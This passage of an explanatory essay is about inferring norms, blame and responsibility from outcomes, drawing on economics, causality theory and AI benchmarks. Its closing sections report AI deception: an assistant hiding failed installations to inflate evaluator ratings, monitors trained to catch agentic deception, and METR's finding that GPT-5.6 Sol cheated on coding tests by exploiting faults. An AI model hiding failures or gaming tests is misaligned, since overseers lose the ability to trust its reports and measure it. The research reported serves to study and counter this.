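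The observer may be able to identify the norm first and then return to the question of what happened. Researchers call this first step *norm identification*. One approach uses sanctions. The observer watches for signs that somebody has broken a norm, notes what that person was doing, and looks for a norm that would explain the reaction. Oren and Meneguzzi (2020) point out in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* that this works well when people often break norms and others openly punish them. If almost everyone complies, there are hardly any sanctions to learn from.

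Oren and Meneguzzi's own method learns from compliance instead. Suppose several people travel from Aberdeen to Paris. A plan-recognition program infers their goal from their movements, and a planning program then lists the other ways they could have reached it. If some routes go through London but nobody takes them, the observer adds "do not travel through London" to the possible prohibitions. Anything shared by all the observed plans is a possible obligation. As the observer sees more journeys, she strikes out obligations that somebody ignored and prohibitions on things that somebody did.

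In this basic version, a single traveller who breaks the rule and goes through London removes the prohibition from the list. Oren and Meneguzzi therefore add a version that, for each possible prohibition, divides the number of times people avoided the act when they could have done it by the number of times they did it. If travellers avoided London on 95 journeys and passed through it on 5, the ratio is 19, and the observer accepts the prohibition if her threshold is below that.

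But travellers would also avoid London if the fares were high. The method cannot yet distinguish a forbidden act from an expensive one, a problem left for later work. When it has only a few journeys to learn from, it also reports many obligations that do not exist. Oren and Meneguzzi mention an unpublished test on a simulated road network, where the method found the norms when every driver complied, but they do not report a detailed evaluation.

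An observer can learn a rule from people's plans and then use it to interpret a sanction. If a traveller receives an unexplained fine, an observer who has learned the London rule from other people's routes can infer that this traveller probably went through London. The inference is not circular, because she learned the rule without relying on the fine.

### How well AI models learn hidden norms

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can learn norms from other agents' behaviour and sanctions. A newcomer enters a simulated place, such as a café or a clothing shop, where 6 to 10 agents move around a grid. The newcomer has a two-step task, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. All the agents are subject to a norm that nobody has explained to the newcomer.

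The researchers wrote 50 norms and made them arbitrary so that the models could not rely on familiar etiquette alone. Some norms put certain areas or doors off limits, and others prescribe how an agent must move, what shape a queue must take or who may use which seats. An agent can always break the norm, but a red cross visible to everyone then appears on it for one step. At least one of the other agents breaks the norm during the learning period, so there is always a violation to learn from.

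The newcomer has 200 steps to learn. After each one, it writes down what it thinks the norm is and how confident it is. The researchers then hold its final belief fixed and test the newcomer on new tasks, both in the same layout and in a different one. In every test, the shortest route breaks the norm. The newcomer succeeds only if it completes both parts of the task without breaking the norm. The table shows how often newcomers succeeded.

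| Newcomer | Same layout | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| People (best result for each norm) | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |

Smaller models almost never succeeded. Claude Opus 5 completed 95.7 per cent of its goals in the familiar layout, so moving through the café was not the main problem. Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures came from not knowing the norm, since telling it the norm raised its success rate from 44.0 to 90.7 per cent. The comparison favours people, because the table counts only the best human performance for each norm. Fifty people took part, covering 25 of the norms.

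The models learned most from their own violations, less from other agents' violations, and almost nothing from watching agents comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly inferred that agents had to keep a certain distance from members of other groups. It observed 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without penalty, but dropped the rule only after it was penalized itself. Every violation in NormGym brings an immediate sanction, so a single unpunished move would have been enough to rule it out. Most human participants said they relied on watching others, either mainly or as much as on their own experience.

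Training helped only a little when Li and colleagues trained a small model on some of the norms and tested it on others of the same type. Its success rate rose from 0 to 13.7 per cent at best, and it still hardly changed its beliefs after observing other agents.

NormGym is easier than most real settings because the norms never change, the newcomer sees every action, and a sanction immediately follows each violation. The sanctions are harder to interpret in *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026). Language models discuss exam questions, and the group shares its reasoning with a newcomer only if the newcomer's message follows a hidden norm, such as replacing the word "because" with "brimble". Otherwise the group answers "No response", without saying what was wrong.

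A newcomer that had only a record of its last ten discussions mostly failed to follow the norms, even when it used a leading model. Adding a separate component to infer the norms helped, though more for some norms and models than for others. Wynn and colleagues then gave the group some meaningless habits. In one case, the norm required a particular symbol, but members also used a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". The newcomer's component inferred that every message had to contain all four. In general, the setups that followed the true norm better also copied more of the meaningless habits, even when the researchers penalised this.

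If members always use all four together, a newcomer cannot tell from watching which one the norm requires. The newcomer has to experiment, for example by leaving out "velmish" and seeing whether the others still reply. The models in NormGym had less trouble with irrelevant habits. Li and colleagues tested eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score, this time giving the other agents an unrelated habit. The model kept that score on six and never mistook the habit for the rule. One reason may be that a red cross follows a particular move, whereas "No response" could refer to anything in the message.

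## When several agents were involved, can the outcome show who acted?

When several people produce a result together, the result can show who acted only if their actions affect it in different ways. Otherwise, an observer may know that somebody broke a norm but not who.

Suppose A bakes cakes and B delivers them. The owner of the bakery requires both to work carefully, but all she learns about each order is whether the customer found it good or bad. An order is good with probability 0.8 if both work, 0.5 if A shirks and 0.4 if B shirks. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.)

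If about half of a long series of orders are good, A may have shirked every time, or B may have shirked at random on three orders out of four, since 1/4 × 0.8 + 3/4 × 0.4 = 0.5. Both patterns would produce the same mixture of good and bad orders, so looking at more orders would not help the owner choose between them.

Now suppose that customers also report what was wrong, and that the probabilities are as follows.

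| | Good | Burnt | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A shirks | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B shirks | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The share of late orders stays at 10 per cent however often A shirks, and the share of burnt orders stays at 10 per cent however often B shirks. Shirking by A therefore never produces the same mixture of results as shirking by B, so the owner can tell them apart over many orders.

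*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin, 1994) uses a general form of this condition. There must be some way of playing the game in which no deviation by one player gives the same outcome probabilities as a deviation by another. According to *Fudenberg Levine and Maskin* (2010), an economist's blog post about the theorem, *pairwise full rank* combines this condition with individual full rank. Individual full rank means that none of a player's actions gives the same outcome probabilities as a mixture of his other actions.

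In the bakery, pairwise full rank means that the three rows of probabilities are linearly independent: no row is a weighted sum of the other two. The rows in the table are independent. Three rows can never be independent with only two outcomes, "good" and "bad". In the first example, the row for A shirking is a quarter of the row for both working plus three quarters of the row for B shirking. If one player has m actions and the other has n, pairwise full rank requires m + n − 1 independent rows, and therefore at least that many possible outcomes.

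Levine and his co-authors needed the condition for a *folk theorem*, a result about what players can achieve when they play the same game repeatedly. Patient enough players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than he could secure alone. This is easier when the outcome points to a particular player. Suppose shirking saves A or B effort worth €5 per order. The owner could make A pay B €20 for every burnt order, and B pay A €20 for every late one. Shirking would then raise A's expected payment by €6, from €2 to €8, which is more than the €5 of effort it saves. The same goes for B. If both work, the payments cancel out on average and the business loses nothing.

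If customers report only "good" or "bad", any payment from A to B after a bad order punishes A but rewards B. The blog post quotes the three economists on an earlier example by Radner, Myerson and Maskin, in which repeated play led to inefficient results. The three economists attribute the inefficiency to the small number of possible outcomes.

The condition compares deviations by one player at a time, so it does not guarantee that the owner could detect A and B shirking together by agreement.

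### Why one round proves little

Suppose the owner expects A to shirk on 10 per cent of orders and B on another 10 per cent, and a customer reports a burnt cake. Out of 1,000 orders, A shirks on 100 and burns 40 of them. B shirks on another 100, of which 10 are burnt by accident. Both work on the other 800, of which 80 are burnt. A therefore shirked on 40 of the 130 burnt orders, so the probability that A shirked on this one is 31 per cent, half the probability that both were working.

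She can learn much more from a hundred orders. If A always works, the number of burnt orders will be between 4 and 16 about 97 per cent of the time. If he shirks on half of them, she can expect about 25 burnt orders and still about 10 late ones. A count of 25 burnt orders would be strong evidence against A if she can rule out other causes, such as a faulty oven.

Even then, she would not know on which orders A had shirked. If he shirked on 50, about 20 of the 25 burnt orders would be among them, and the other five would be accidents. He would also have shirked on about 30 orders that were not burnt. The owner might reasonably end A's contract because of the pattern, but if she fined him for one particular burnt order, there would be a one-in-five chance that it was an accident.

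### Why sharing the output is not enough

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, shows why a team cannot replace this information by giving every member a share of what it produces. *Moral hazard* is the temptation to make less effort when others cannot observe it and bear part of the resulting loss. As Rasmusen (1987) summarises the theorem, a contract that divides all of a team's output among its members cannot induce them to choose the efficient levels of effort.

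The theorem assumes that members choose their efforts separately, can each work a little more or less, and care only about their pay minus the cost of their effort. *Moral Hazard*, a set of lecture notes, adds that output depends on effort and chance does not affect it. A shortfall therefore proves that somebody worked too little, so the observer in this theorem knows more than the bakery owner.

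For example, two partners pick fruit and split the takings equally. Each hour of work brings in €20. They get tired, so after h hours, the effort of carrying on is equivalent to losing €2.50 × h per hour. The partnership would do best if both worked eight hours, when this loss reaches €20 per hour. But each partner receives only €10 from an extra hour of work, so both stop after four hours. With ten partners, each would receive €2 and stop after 48 minutes.

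Border, in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives the general calculation. Let x be the team's output, aᵢ the effort of member i, vᵢ(aᵢ) the cost of that effort, and sᵢ(x) the member's share. A dash marks the rate at which a quantity changes. For the efficient efforts and for the efforts that members choose, respectively,

∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ)

sᵢ′(x) × ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ)

The two can agree only if sᵢ′(x) = 1 for every member, so that each receives the whole of any extra euro. But the shares must add up to x, so the members have only that one euro to share.

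Border points out that this calculation covers only smooth sharing rules. A rule with sudden jumps does not help either, because any member could have caused a small shortfall. If output is €1 too low, every member must lose about €1, or one of them would gain by slacking. In a team of ten, the members must therefore lose about €10 between them. Only €1 of output is missing, so the other €9 has to leave the team.

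Holmstrom's solution is to have an outsider run a pay scheme that does not balance the budget. Suppose an owner pays the two fruit pickers €160 each if the takings reach €320, and otherwise keeps everything. A picker who expects the other to work eight hours will do the same, because he then earns €160 for effort that costs him €80, and would earn nothing if he worked less. Holmstrom concludes that firms in which ownership and labour are partly separate have an advantage over partnerships.

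The owner does not need to know who slacked, but the scheme treats a picker who worked all day as harshly as one who slept. It could also fail if neither picker trusts the other to work. Because the owner profits if the takings come to €319, the pickers also have to trust her not to spoil some of the fruit.

When mistakes can happen by chance, collective punishment becomes harder to sustain as the group grows. If 100 people each make an accidental mistake 1 per cent of the time, at least one mistake will occur in 63 per cent of rounds even if everyone tries, so a group that punished all its members after any mistake would punish them in most rounds.

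Information about individuals can replace the outsider. *How to share it out* (2017) describes a rule that divides the entire output among the partners and still induces efficient effort, by also basing their pay on a signal such as a ranking of how hard each partner worked. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) notes that repeated play can also solve the problem if the members promise one another bonuses that it is in their interest to pay.

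### How responsible is each person?

An observer who knows exactly what each agent did may still not know how responsible each one was for the result. Chockler and Halpern (2018) propose a measure of this responsibility in *Responsibility and Blame*, having first published the measure in 2003.

Suppose eleven people vote, and Mr B beats Mr G by 6 votes to 5. If any of B's supporters had voted the other way, he would have lost. If he wins 11–0, no single vote makes a difference, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody's vote helped to elect him. Chockler and Halpern therefore ask whether the result would depend on a person's vote if some of the other votes were different. If so, the vote is a cause of the result, and its *degree of responsibility* is

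1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the result depends on that vote. At 11–0, five others would have to switch to make it 6–5, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. At 1,001–0 it is 1/501. At 6–5 no other changes are needed, so each of B's six supporters has a degree of 1, and those who voted for G have 0. As this shows, the degrees need not add up to 1.

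Now suppose the ballot is secret and an observer learns only the count. If it is 11–0, she knows how everybody voted, but each voter is only slightly responsible. If it is 6–5, she knows that six people are fully responsible but not which six.

The degree of responsibility can also depend on details that the result does not show. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and either rock alone would break it. If the rocks hit at the same moment, each throw has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's throw is not a cause and his degree is 0. Suzy's degree is then 1 if the analyst may consider a case in which Billy throws and misses, or 1/2 if the analyst excludes that case because Billy never misses. Someone who finds only broken glass and two rocks cannot tell which of these figures applies.

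Chockler and Halpern define *blame* separately, because a person may not have known what an action would do. The degree of blame is the responsibility the person could have expected to bear, given what they believed before acting:

blame = Σ_s P(s) × (degree of responsibility in s)

Here s ranges over the situations the person considered possible, and P(s) is the probability they gave to each. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each thought all ten were equally likely to have the live bullets, every marksman's degree of blame is 1/10.

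An observer who does not know who had the live bullets would also put each marksman's expected responsibility at 1/10, but that figure reflects her uncertainty. If one marksman had secretly checked his rifle and found live bullets, his degree of blame would be 1, while her estimate of his responsibility would still be 1/10. She therefore has to infer what a person believed, as well as what they did, to judge how much to blame them.

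What the person ought to have believed may also matter. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose patient dies from a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the doctor had no idea of the danger, his degree of blame is 0. A lawyer might reply that the danger was well documented and that the doctor should have checked the patient's blood pressure. His degree of blame is high if he is judged by what he should have known.

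The definitions leave out the person's intentions and alternatives, so they are not enough to determine moral responsibility. They do capture part of how people judge. In the fishermen experiment from the previous section, blame depended partly on how close each man's choice came to changing the result.

### When agents respond to one another

The voters do not react to each other's choices, but agents who act in sequence often do. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies this case in a model where several agents act over a series of steps. Each agent sees only part of the situation, and chance may affect what happens.

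In one of their examples, a bodyguard can put an antidote in either the water or the wine of the man he is protecting. An assassin watches him and poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine and the man dies. According to a standard definition of causation by Halpern and Pearl, the bodyguard's choice was one cause of the death, because the man would have lived if the antidote had been in the wine and the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But if the bodyguard had chosen the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water.

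Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition that excludes the bodyguard. It is based on the smallest sets of changes that would have prevented the outcome. Changing the assassin's choice alone would have saved the man, so the set does not need to include a change to the bodyguard's choice.

Their definition also considers what each agent knew when it acted. Suppose an assassin has two chances to poison a glass of water. He poisons it at the first, and does nothing at the second because he knows the water is already poisoned. If he had passed up the first chance, he would have known the water was still safe and poisoned it at the second, so saving the victim would require stopping him both times. Because what he knew at the second chance depended on what he did at the first, Triantafyllou and colleagues count only the first poisoning as a cause. They treat stopping him at the second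 chance as a condition for testing that cause.

Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, this assassin's degree of responsibility is 1/2, because two actions would have had to change. It would be 1 if he had planned to use only his first chance, so being more determined to kill lowers his responsibility. Triantafyllou and colleagues prevent this by not letting changes to an agent's own later actions reduce its responsibility, so the assassin's degree is 1 in both cases. Their methods also average over the different causes that include an agent's actions, since an agent with more ways to change the result had more power over it.

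The researchers compared the definitions on 250 simulated games of Goofspiel, a card game, in which two partners failed to beat another pair. In one simple game that ended 0–0, a program found 19 ways the partners could have won by changing at most four moves. Which partner was more responsible depended on how the researchers weighted these 19 ways. When they corrected older definitions of causation to meet their two requirements, the largest total change in the partners' degrees of responsibility was between 50 and 112 per cent, depending on the method.

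The agents in this model see only part of the situation, but the analyst sees everything, including how each agent chooses its actions and how every chance event turned out. To use the method, an observer who has only the result must therefore first reconstruct what happened. Triantafyllou and colleagues also point out that two models can fit the same behaviour equally well yet differ on what would have happened if an agent had acted differently.

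The program that found the causes checked every possible alternative, which is practical only for small problems. In *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) use a more selective search to reduce the computation.

### Which AI agent made the mistake?

Developers face a practical version of this problem when several AI agents fail at a joint task. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can identify the agent responsible and the step where it went wrong. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 annotated failures from 127 systems whose agents took turns to act. A program assembled most of these systems for particular tasks, but the dataset also includes failures by Magentic-One, a hand-designed system with five agents for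 jobs such as browsing the web and reading files.

Zhang and colleagues call a mistake *decisive* if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If there are several such mistakes, they take the earliest. They assume that the agents act correctly after the correction. So if two mistakes would each have ruined the task, only the first is decisive, whereas Chockler and Halpern's measure would give each a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

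Three experts each spent 23 to 31 hours labelling the failures. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels and sometimes disagreed, so they discussed these cases until they agreed. The correct answers in the dataset are therefore expert judgments about what would have happened.

The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, and tried three methods. In the first, the model read the whole log at once. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped when it found a mistake. In the third, it repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. The table averages the results over both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the original task.

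| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

Reading everything at once helped the model compare the agents, but it found the mistaken step less often than guessing would have. All three methods almost never found the right step in the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps. Near misses were more common. On Magentic-One's logs, the first method came within five steps of the mistake 43 per cent of the time.

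GPT-4o did somewhat better when it combined methods, first using the whole log to choose an agent and then examining only that agent's steps. It found the correct step in 12.3 per cent of Magentic-One's failures, compared with 7.9 per cent for the best single method, but this required almost nine times as much text as reading the log once. Two models built for longer reasoning, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, did better than GPT-4o on some measures and worse on others. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the scores do not show what newer ones can do.

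The models in this test had the full log of the agents' actions and only had to judge which action mattered, so an observer who saw only the failed result would have a harder task. As in the bakery, it was easier to find a pattern over many cases than to explain one. When Zhang and colleagues added up the answers for all of Magentic-One's failures, each of the three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the agent that most often made the decisive mistake.

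## What changes when agents know they are judged by outcomes?

Most of the agents in the earlier sections acted without considering the observer. An agent who knows that somebody will judge the outcome may behave better, or may make the outcome look better than it is. Either response changes what the observer can infer from the outcome.

### Paying for results when nobody sees the work

Economists speak of *hidden action* when a *principal*, such as an employer, cannot observe what an agent does and has to pay him by results. Holmstrom (1979) modelled this situation in *Moral hazard and observability*. The agent privately chooses an action, usually a level of effort, which together with chance produces a result that both sides can see. Before he acts, the principal commits to a rule that fixes his pay for every possible result. The rule must make the agent willing to take the job and make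 the action the principal wants the best one for him.

For example, a salesman wins an order with probability 0.8 if he prepares and 0.5 if he doesn't. (The figures in the worked examples are invented.) Preparing costs him effort equivalent to €3. He is *risk neutral*, which means that he cares only about what he earns on average. If the owner pays a bonus of b for an order, he will prepare if

0.8b − 3 ≥ 0.5b

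so the bonus must be at least €10. At exactly €10 he does equally well either way, and Holmstrom assumes that such an agent does what the principal prefers.

The owner can make the same calculation, so she knows before the result comes in that the salesman will prepare. If she employs 1,000 such salesmen, all of them prepare, but 200 still fail to win the order and lose the bonus.

Failure is two and a half times as probable without preparation as with it, so an observer who knew nothing about the bonus, and thought preparing and shirking equally likely beforehand, would put the probability of shirking at 71 per cent after a failure. But the owner starts from a probability of zero, and no likelihood ratio can raise it. Holmstrom concedes this point in a footnote. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) calls it surprising that the best pay rule still looks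 as if the principal were drawing inferences, when there is "nothing to infer" by the time she sees the result.

She withholds the bonus because the salesmen would stop preparing if they expected her to forgive failures, since they would get €10 either way. Without preparation, 500 of the 1,000 would fail.

In practice, an owner rarely knows every agent's costs. Suppose preparation costs one salesman in ten €4 instead of €3. A bonus of €10 is too small for these 100 men, so they shirk and 50 of them fail, along with 180 of the 900 who prepare. A salesman who fails now has a 22 per cent chance of having shirked. If the owner raises the bonus to €14, everybody prepares and a failure is once again no evidence of shirking. The base rate of shirking depends on the bonus, so an observer who uses the rate from a year with a different bonus will misjudge the salesmen.

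Some results do prove shirking. In one of Holmstrom's examples, output equals the agent's effort plus a random amount between 0 and 1. If the principal wants an effort of 5, an output of 4.9 shows that the agent did less. She can threaten a severe penalty for any output below 5, and a rational agent will work hard enough that she never has to impose it. But if every output is possible whatever the agent does, she has to penalise some agents who did as she wanted.

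### The best pay rule

Penalising bad luck is costly if the agent is *risk averse*, because he will want higher average pay to make up for the uncertainty. Holmstrom works out how pay should then vary with the result. If the principal is risk neutral, the best rule satisfies

1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ × f_a(x, a) / f(x, a)

Here s(x) is the agent's pay when the result is x. The function u measures how much he values money, and u′ is the value to him of one more euro. An extra euro is worth less to him the more he has, so 1/u′ rises with his pay. The function f(x, a) is the probability of the result x if he takes action a (or the probability density, if results vary continuously), and f_a(x, a) is the rate at which f changes as he works harder.

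The other two symbols, λ and μ, come from the conditions on the rule. λ sets the basic level of pay and reflects the value of making the agent better off. μ reflects how hard it is to make him want to choose a. Holmstrom proves that μ is positive when effort is unpleasant and more effort improves the results. The agent therefore gets more than the basic level for results that extra effort makes more likely, and less for results that extra effort makes less likely.

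When effort is either low (L) or high (H), the fraction f_a/f becomes 1 − f_L(x)/f_H(x), which depends only on the likelihood ratio. For the salesman, it is 1 − 0.5/0.8 = 0.375 after a success and 1 − 0.5/0.2 = −1.5 after a failure. The adjustment is larger after a failure because failure is stronger evidence about effort than success.

Suppose he values pay of €w at 2√w, preparing takes 3 off that value, and he won't take the job unless he expects at least 9 after subtracting it. Under the best rule, the owner pays him €49 for an order and €4 for a failure, which costs her €40 on average. If she could see whether he prepared, she could offer him a fixed €36 on condition that he did, and he would be equally well off. Hidden action therefore costs her €4. If the agent is risk-neutral, it need not cost her anything, and Harris and Raviv (1979) found that she then gains nothing by monitoring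 what he does.

### Which evidence belongs in the contract

The owner may be able to reduce the €4 by collecting more evidence. According to Holmstrom's *informativeness principle*, a further signal y belongs in the contract if and only if it adds information about the action to what the result already provides. Formally, y is useless when

f(x, y, a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a)

because the action then affects only the part that doesn't contain y. Statisticians call x a *sufficient statistic* in this case.

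Even a very unreliable signal can help the owner. Suppose a supervisor looks in once. She finds the salesman at his desk with probability 0.6 if he prepares and 0.5 if he doesn't, regardless of whether he later wins the order. When the owner makes the best use of this signal in the contract, the salesman's average pay falls from €40 to about €39.60. If he fails to win the order, he now gets about €12 if the supervisor found him at his desk and less than €1 if she didn't, even though the owner knows in both cases that he prepared.

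The principle also shows which evidence to include and which to leave out. In the factory example, a contract based on one river gauge should ignore a second gauge that always agrees with the first, but should include the weather report, even though the factory cannot influence the weather. Employers can similarly compare a worker's results with those of other workers to distinguish poor performance from a bad year.

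Holmstrom applies the principle to insurance. If locking the doors makes a burglary less likely but has no effect on how much a burglar takes, an insurer can't learn anything about the customer's precautions from the size of the loss. A risk-neutral insurer should therefore charge the customer a fixed amount after any burglary and cover the rest. In another of his examples, a repairman looks after some parts of a machine but not others. When the machine breaks down, he should get more if the part that failed was outside his care than if it was one he looked after.

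The principle does not determine whether a signal is worth its cost. Holmstrom points out that a principal can save money by investigating only after bad results, or by checking at random.

The best pay rule sometimes pays less for a better result. Suppose a farm's harvest is about 40 tonnes in a bad year if the farmer is idle and 50 if he works, and about 80 and 90 in a good year. If the landlord can't observe what kind of year it was, a harvest of 80 suggests idleness and one of 50 suggests hard work, so the best rule pays more for 50 than for 80. But a farmer with 80 tonnes could then gain by secretly burning 30. Holmström points out in his lecture that when agents can destroy output, pay must never fall as output rises.

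### Price wars without cheats

Companies that secretly agree to keep prices high face a similar problem, because each can gain by selling more than its share. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) describes a cartel in which no firm can see how much the others produce. All of them see the market price, which depends on total output and random changes in demand.

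The firms restrict their output until the price falls below an agreed *trigger price*. Each firm then produces the amount that is best for it given what the others produce, as it would without an agreement. This price war lasts for a fixed time, and then the firms restrict their output again. As with the fruit pickers in the previous section, the whole group suffers because no one can single out a culprit.

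Suppose the price has a 2.5 per cent chance of falling below the trigger each week, and a price war costs each firm €400,000. If one firm secretly sold more, the chance would rise to 5 per cent. The extra risk would cost that firm €10,000 a week on average, so it keeps to the agreement if the extra sales would bring in less than that. In equilibrium, the marginal gain from overproducing equals the marginal loss from a higher risk of a price war.

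As a result, no firm ever cheats. The firms can work this out, so they know that a low price reflects weak demand. They start the price war anyway, because otherwise each would have a reason to sell more. Once it has begun, no firm can do better by holding back on its own.

In a numerical example, Green and Porter assume that each week's price has a 2.5 per cent chance of triggering a price war that lasts ten weeks. A price war then starts about once a year. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s, an industry that Green and Porter think fits their model well.

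In this model, recurring price wars keep the cartel together, whereas economists had usually taken a sudden price war as a sign that a cartel was breaking down or trying to drive off a new competitor. A regulator who sees recurring price wars should therefore not conclude that the firms are competing and can be left alone. The pattern of prices over several years may show that there is a cartel, even though no single low price shows that a firm has cheated.

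### Improving the measure instead of the work

The salesman and the cartel members can influence the result only through their work or output, but many agents can also influence the measure directly. In Holmström's lecture, a salesperson who has met her monthly target, or can no longer reach it, may hold back orders until the next month. A fixed commission on every sale removes the reason to do this.

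A commission works less well when an employee can fake the results it rewards. Suppose a bank pays an employee for each new account, and he can either find real customers or open false accounts that nobody wants. Each real account is worth €1 to the bank, and false ones are worth nothing. If both kinds are equally easy to produce, and each becomes harder as he produces more of it, half his accounts will be false whatever the commission is. The bank can work this out, so it is not deceived, but the employee still wastes effort on false accounts. When the difficulty rises steadily, the best commission is €0.50, half of what it would be if he could open only real accounts.

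The American bank Wells Fargo measured its branch managers' sales every day and tightened their targets. Some managers opened accounts in customers' names without telling them. According to Holmström, these accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it later paid $185 million in penalties. A later section discusses how investigators have detected similar manipulation by teachers.

### When the judge sees only part of the work

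In Holmstrom's model, the principal knows how the agent will respond to the contract. A judge who does not know this can be deceived. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this possibility in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common way of training AI models. Human evaluators compare examples of a model's behaviour, and a program trains the model to do what they seem to prefer. The model may search the web or run software in the background, and the evaluators may see only a summary. Earlier theory assumed that evaluators see everything that matters.

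Let G(s) be the true value of a sequence of events s to the evaluator. She sees only part of s, forms a belief about the rest, and gives it an apparent value G_obs(s), which is the average true value of the sequences she considers possible. Lang and colleagues define her errors as

overestimation: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

underestimation: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

A *policy* is the model's way of choosing actions. Let J be the average true value of a policy and J_obs its average apparent value. Compared with another policy, a policy shows

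*deceptive inflation* if its average E⁺ is higher and its J_obs is higher;

*overjustification* if its average E⁻ is lower and its J is lower.

In deceptive inflation, the model looks better because the evaluator overestimates it more. In overjustification, the model gives up real value to keep the evaluator from underestimating it. Neither definition requires the model to intend anything.

Lang and colleagues prove that, if events alone determine what the evaluator sees, a policy that looks best but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a policy that is best but doesn't look it. Training on the evaluator's feedback therefore leads to at least one of the two whenever it favours the wrong policies.

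This follows from the definitions, because J_obs − J equals the average E⁺ minus the average E⁻. The policy that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so its difference must be larger. Either its average E⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its average E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification.

Both failures occur in simple examples in which an assistant installs software and the evaluator sees only a log. The figures are again invented. An installation works half the time. Success is worth 10 to the evaluator, a failure with an error message is worth −4, and a failure the assistant hides is worth −6. Doing nothing is worth 0. So an honest attempt is worth 3 on average, and an attempt that hides any failure is worth 2.

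A hidden failure leaves an empty log. If the evaluator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an empty log hides a failure, and that otherwise the assistant did nothing, she values the empty log at −0.6. The dishonest attempt then appears to be worth 4.7, so training favours it. Training would no longer favour the dishonest attempt if she put the chance of a hidden failure above two thirds.

An evaluator's suspicion can cause the opposite failure. Suppose another installation always works, and its log normally records only errors. A success with an empty log is worth 10 to the evaluator, and a success with a long report is worth 8 because she would rather not read it. If she thinks an empty log is equally likely to mean that the installation worked or that the assistant did nothing, she values that outcome at only 5, and training favours the long report.

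If the evaluator knew the assistant's policy and reasoned perfectly, she would not be deceived. She would know that an empty log from the dishonest assistant always means a hidden failure, and would correctly value its policy at 2. Lang and colleagues consider this case unrealistic. The owner in Holmstrom's model is in the same position, since she knows what the salesman does before she sees any result.

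A more practical remedy is to give the training program information about what the evaluator can see and what she tends to believe. In four small simulations with artificial evaluators, the standard method never found the best policy. A method that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. But even unlimited feedback may leave her values uncertain. If a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was ready to hide errors, her choices reveal only the average value she gives to the two cases.

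*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) considers assistants that affect what a person can observe. It defines interference as an action that leaves the person with less information about the situation than another available action would. *RLHS* (2025) points out that people may also misjudge advice because its consequences come later, which is a different problem from not seeing what the assistant did.

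Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, trained small language models on role-playing, web-search and shopping tasks, and several kinds of deception emerged. They trained a second model, the monitor, to read the full record and point out deception. A separate verifier checked the monitor's accusations, and the first model lost points for those the verifier upheld. In theory, the first model does better by not deceiving when the expected penalty exceeds what it gains from deception, provided the verifier doesn't make large errors. In the role-playing tasks, the method reduced deception 26 per cent more effectively than the best alternative they tested. It still helped when the monitor was weaker than the model it monitored. But the monitor could read the whole record, so the method doesn't help an observer who has only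 the result.

### What a passed test shows

If a model can pass a test by breaking the rules, a pass alone does not show that it can do the task.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, met this problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure the *50 per cent time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It then estimates the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

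METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it improves its score by exploiting faults in the test or using methods the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR's estimate depends heavily on how it scores these attempts.

| Detected cheating counts as | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
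|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| No result (attempt discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | none reported |

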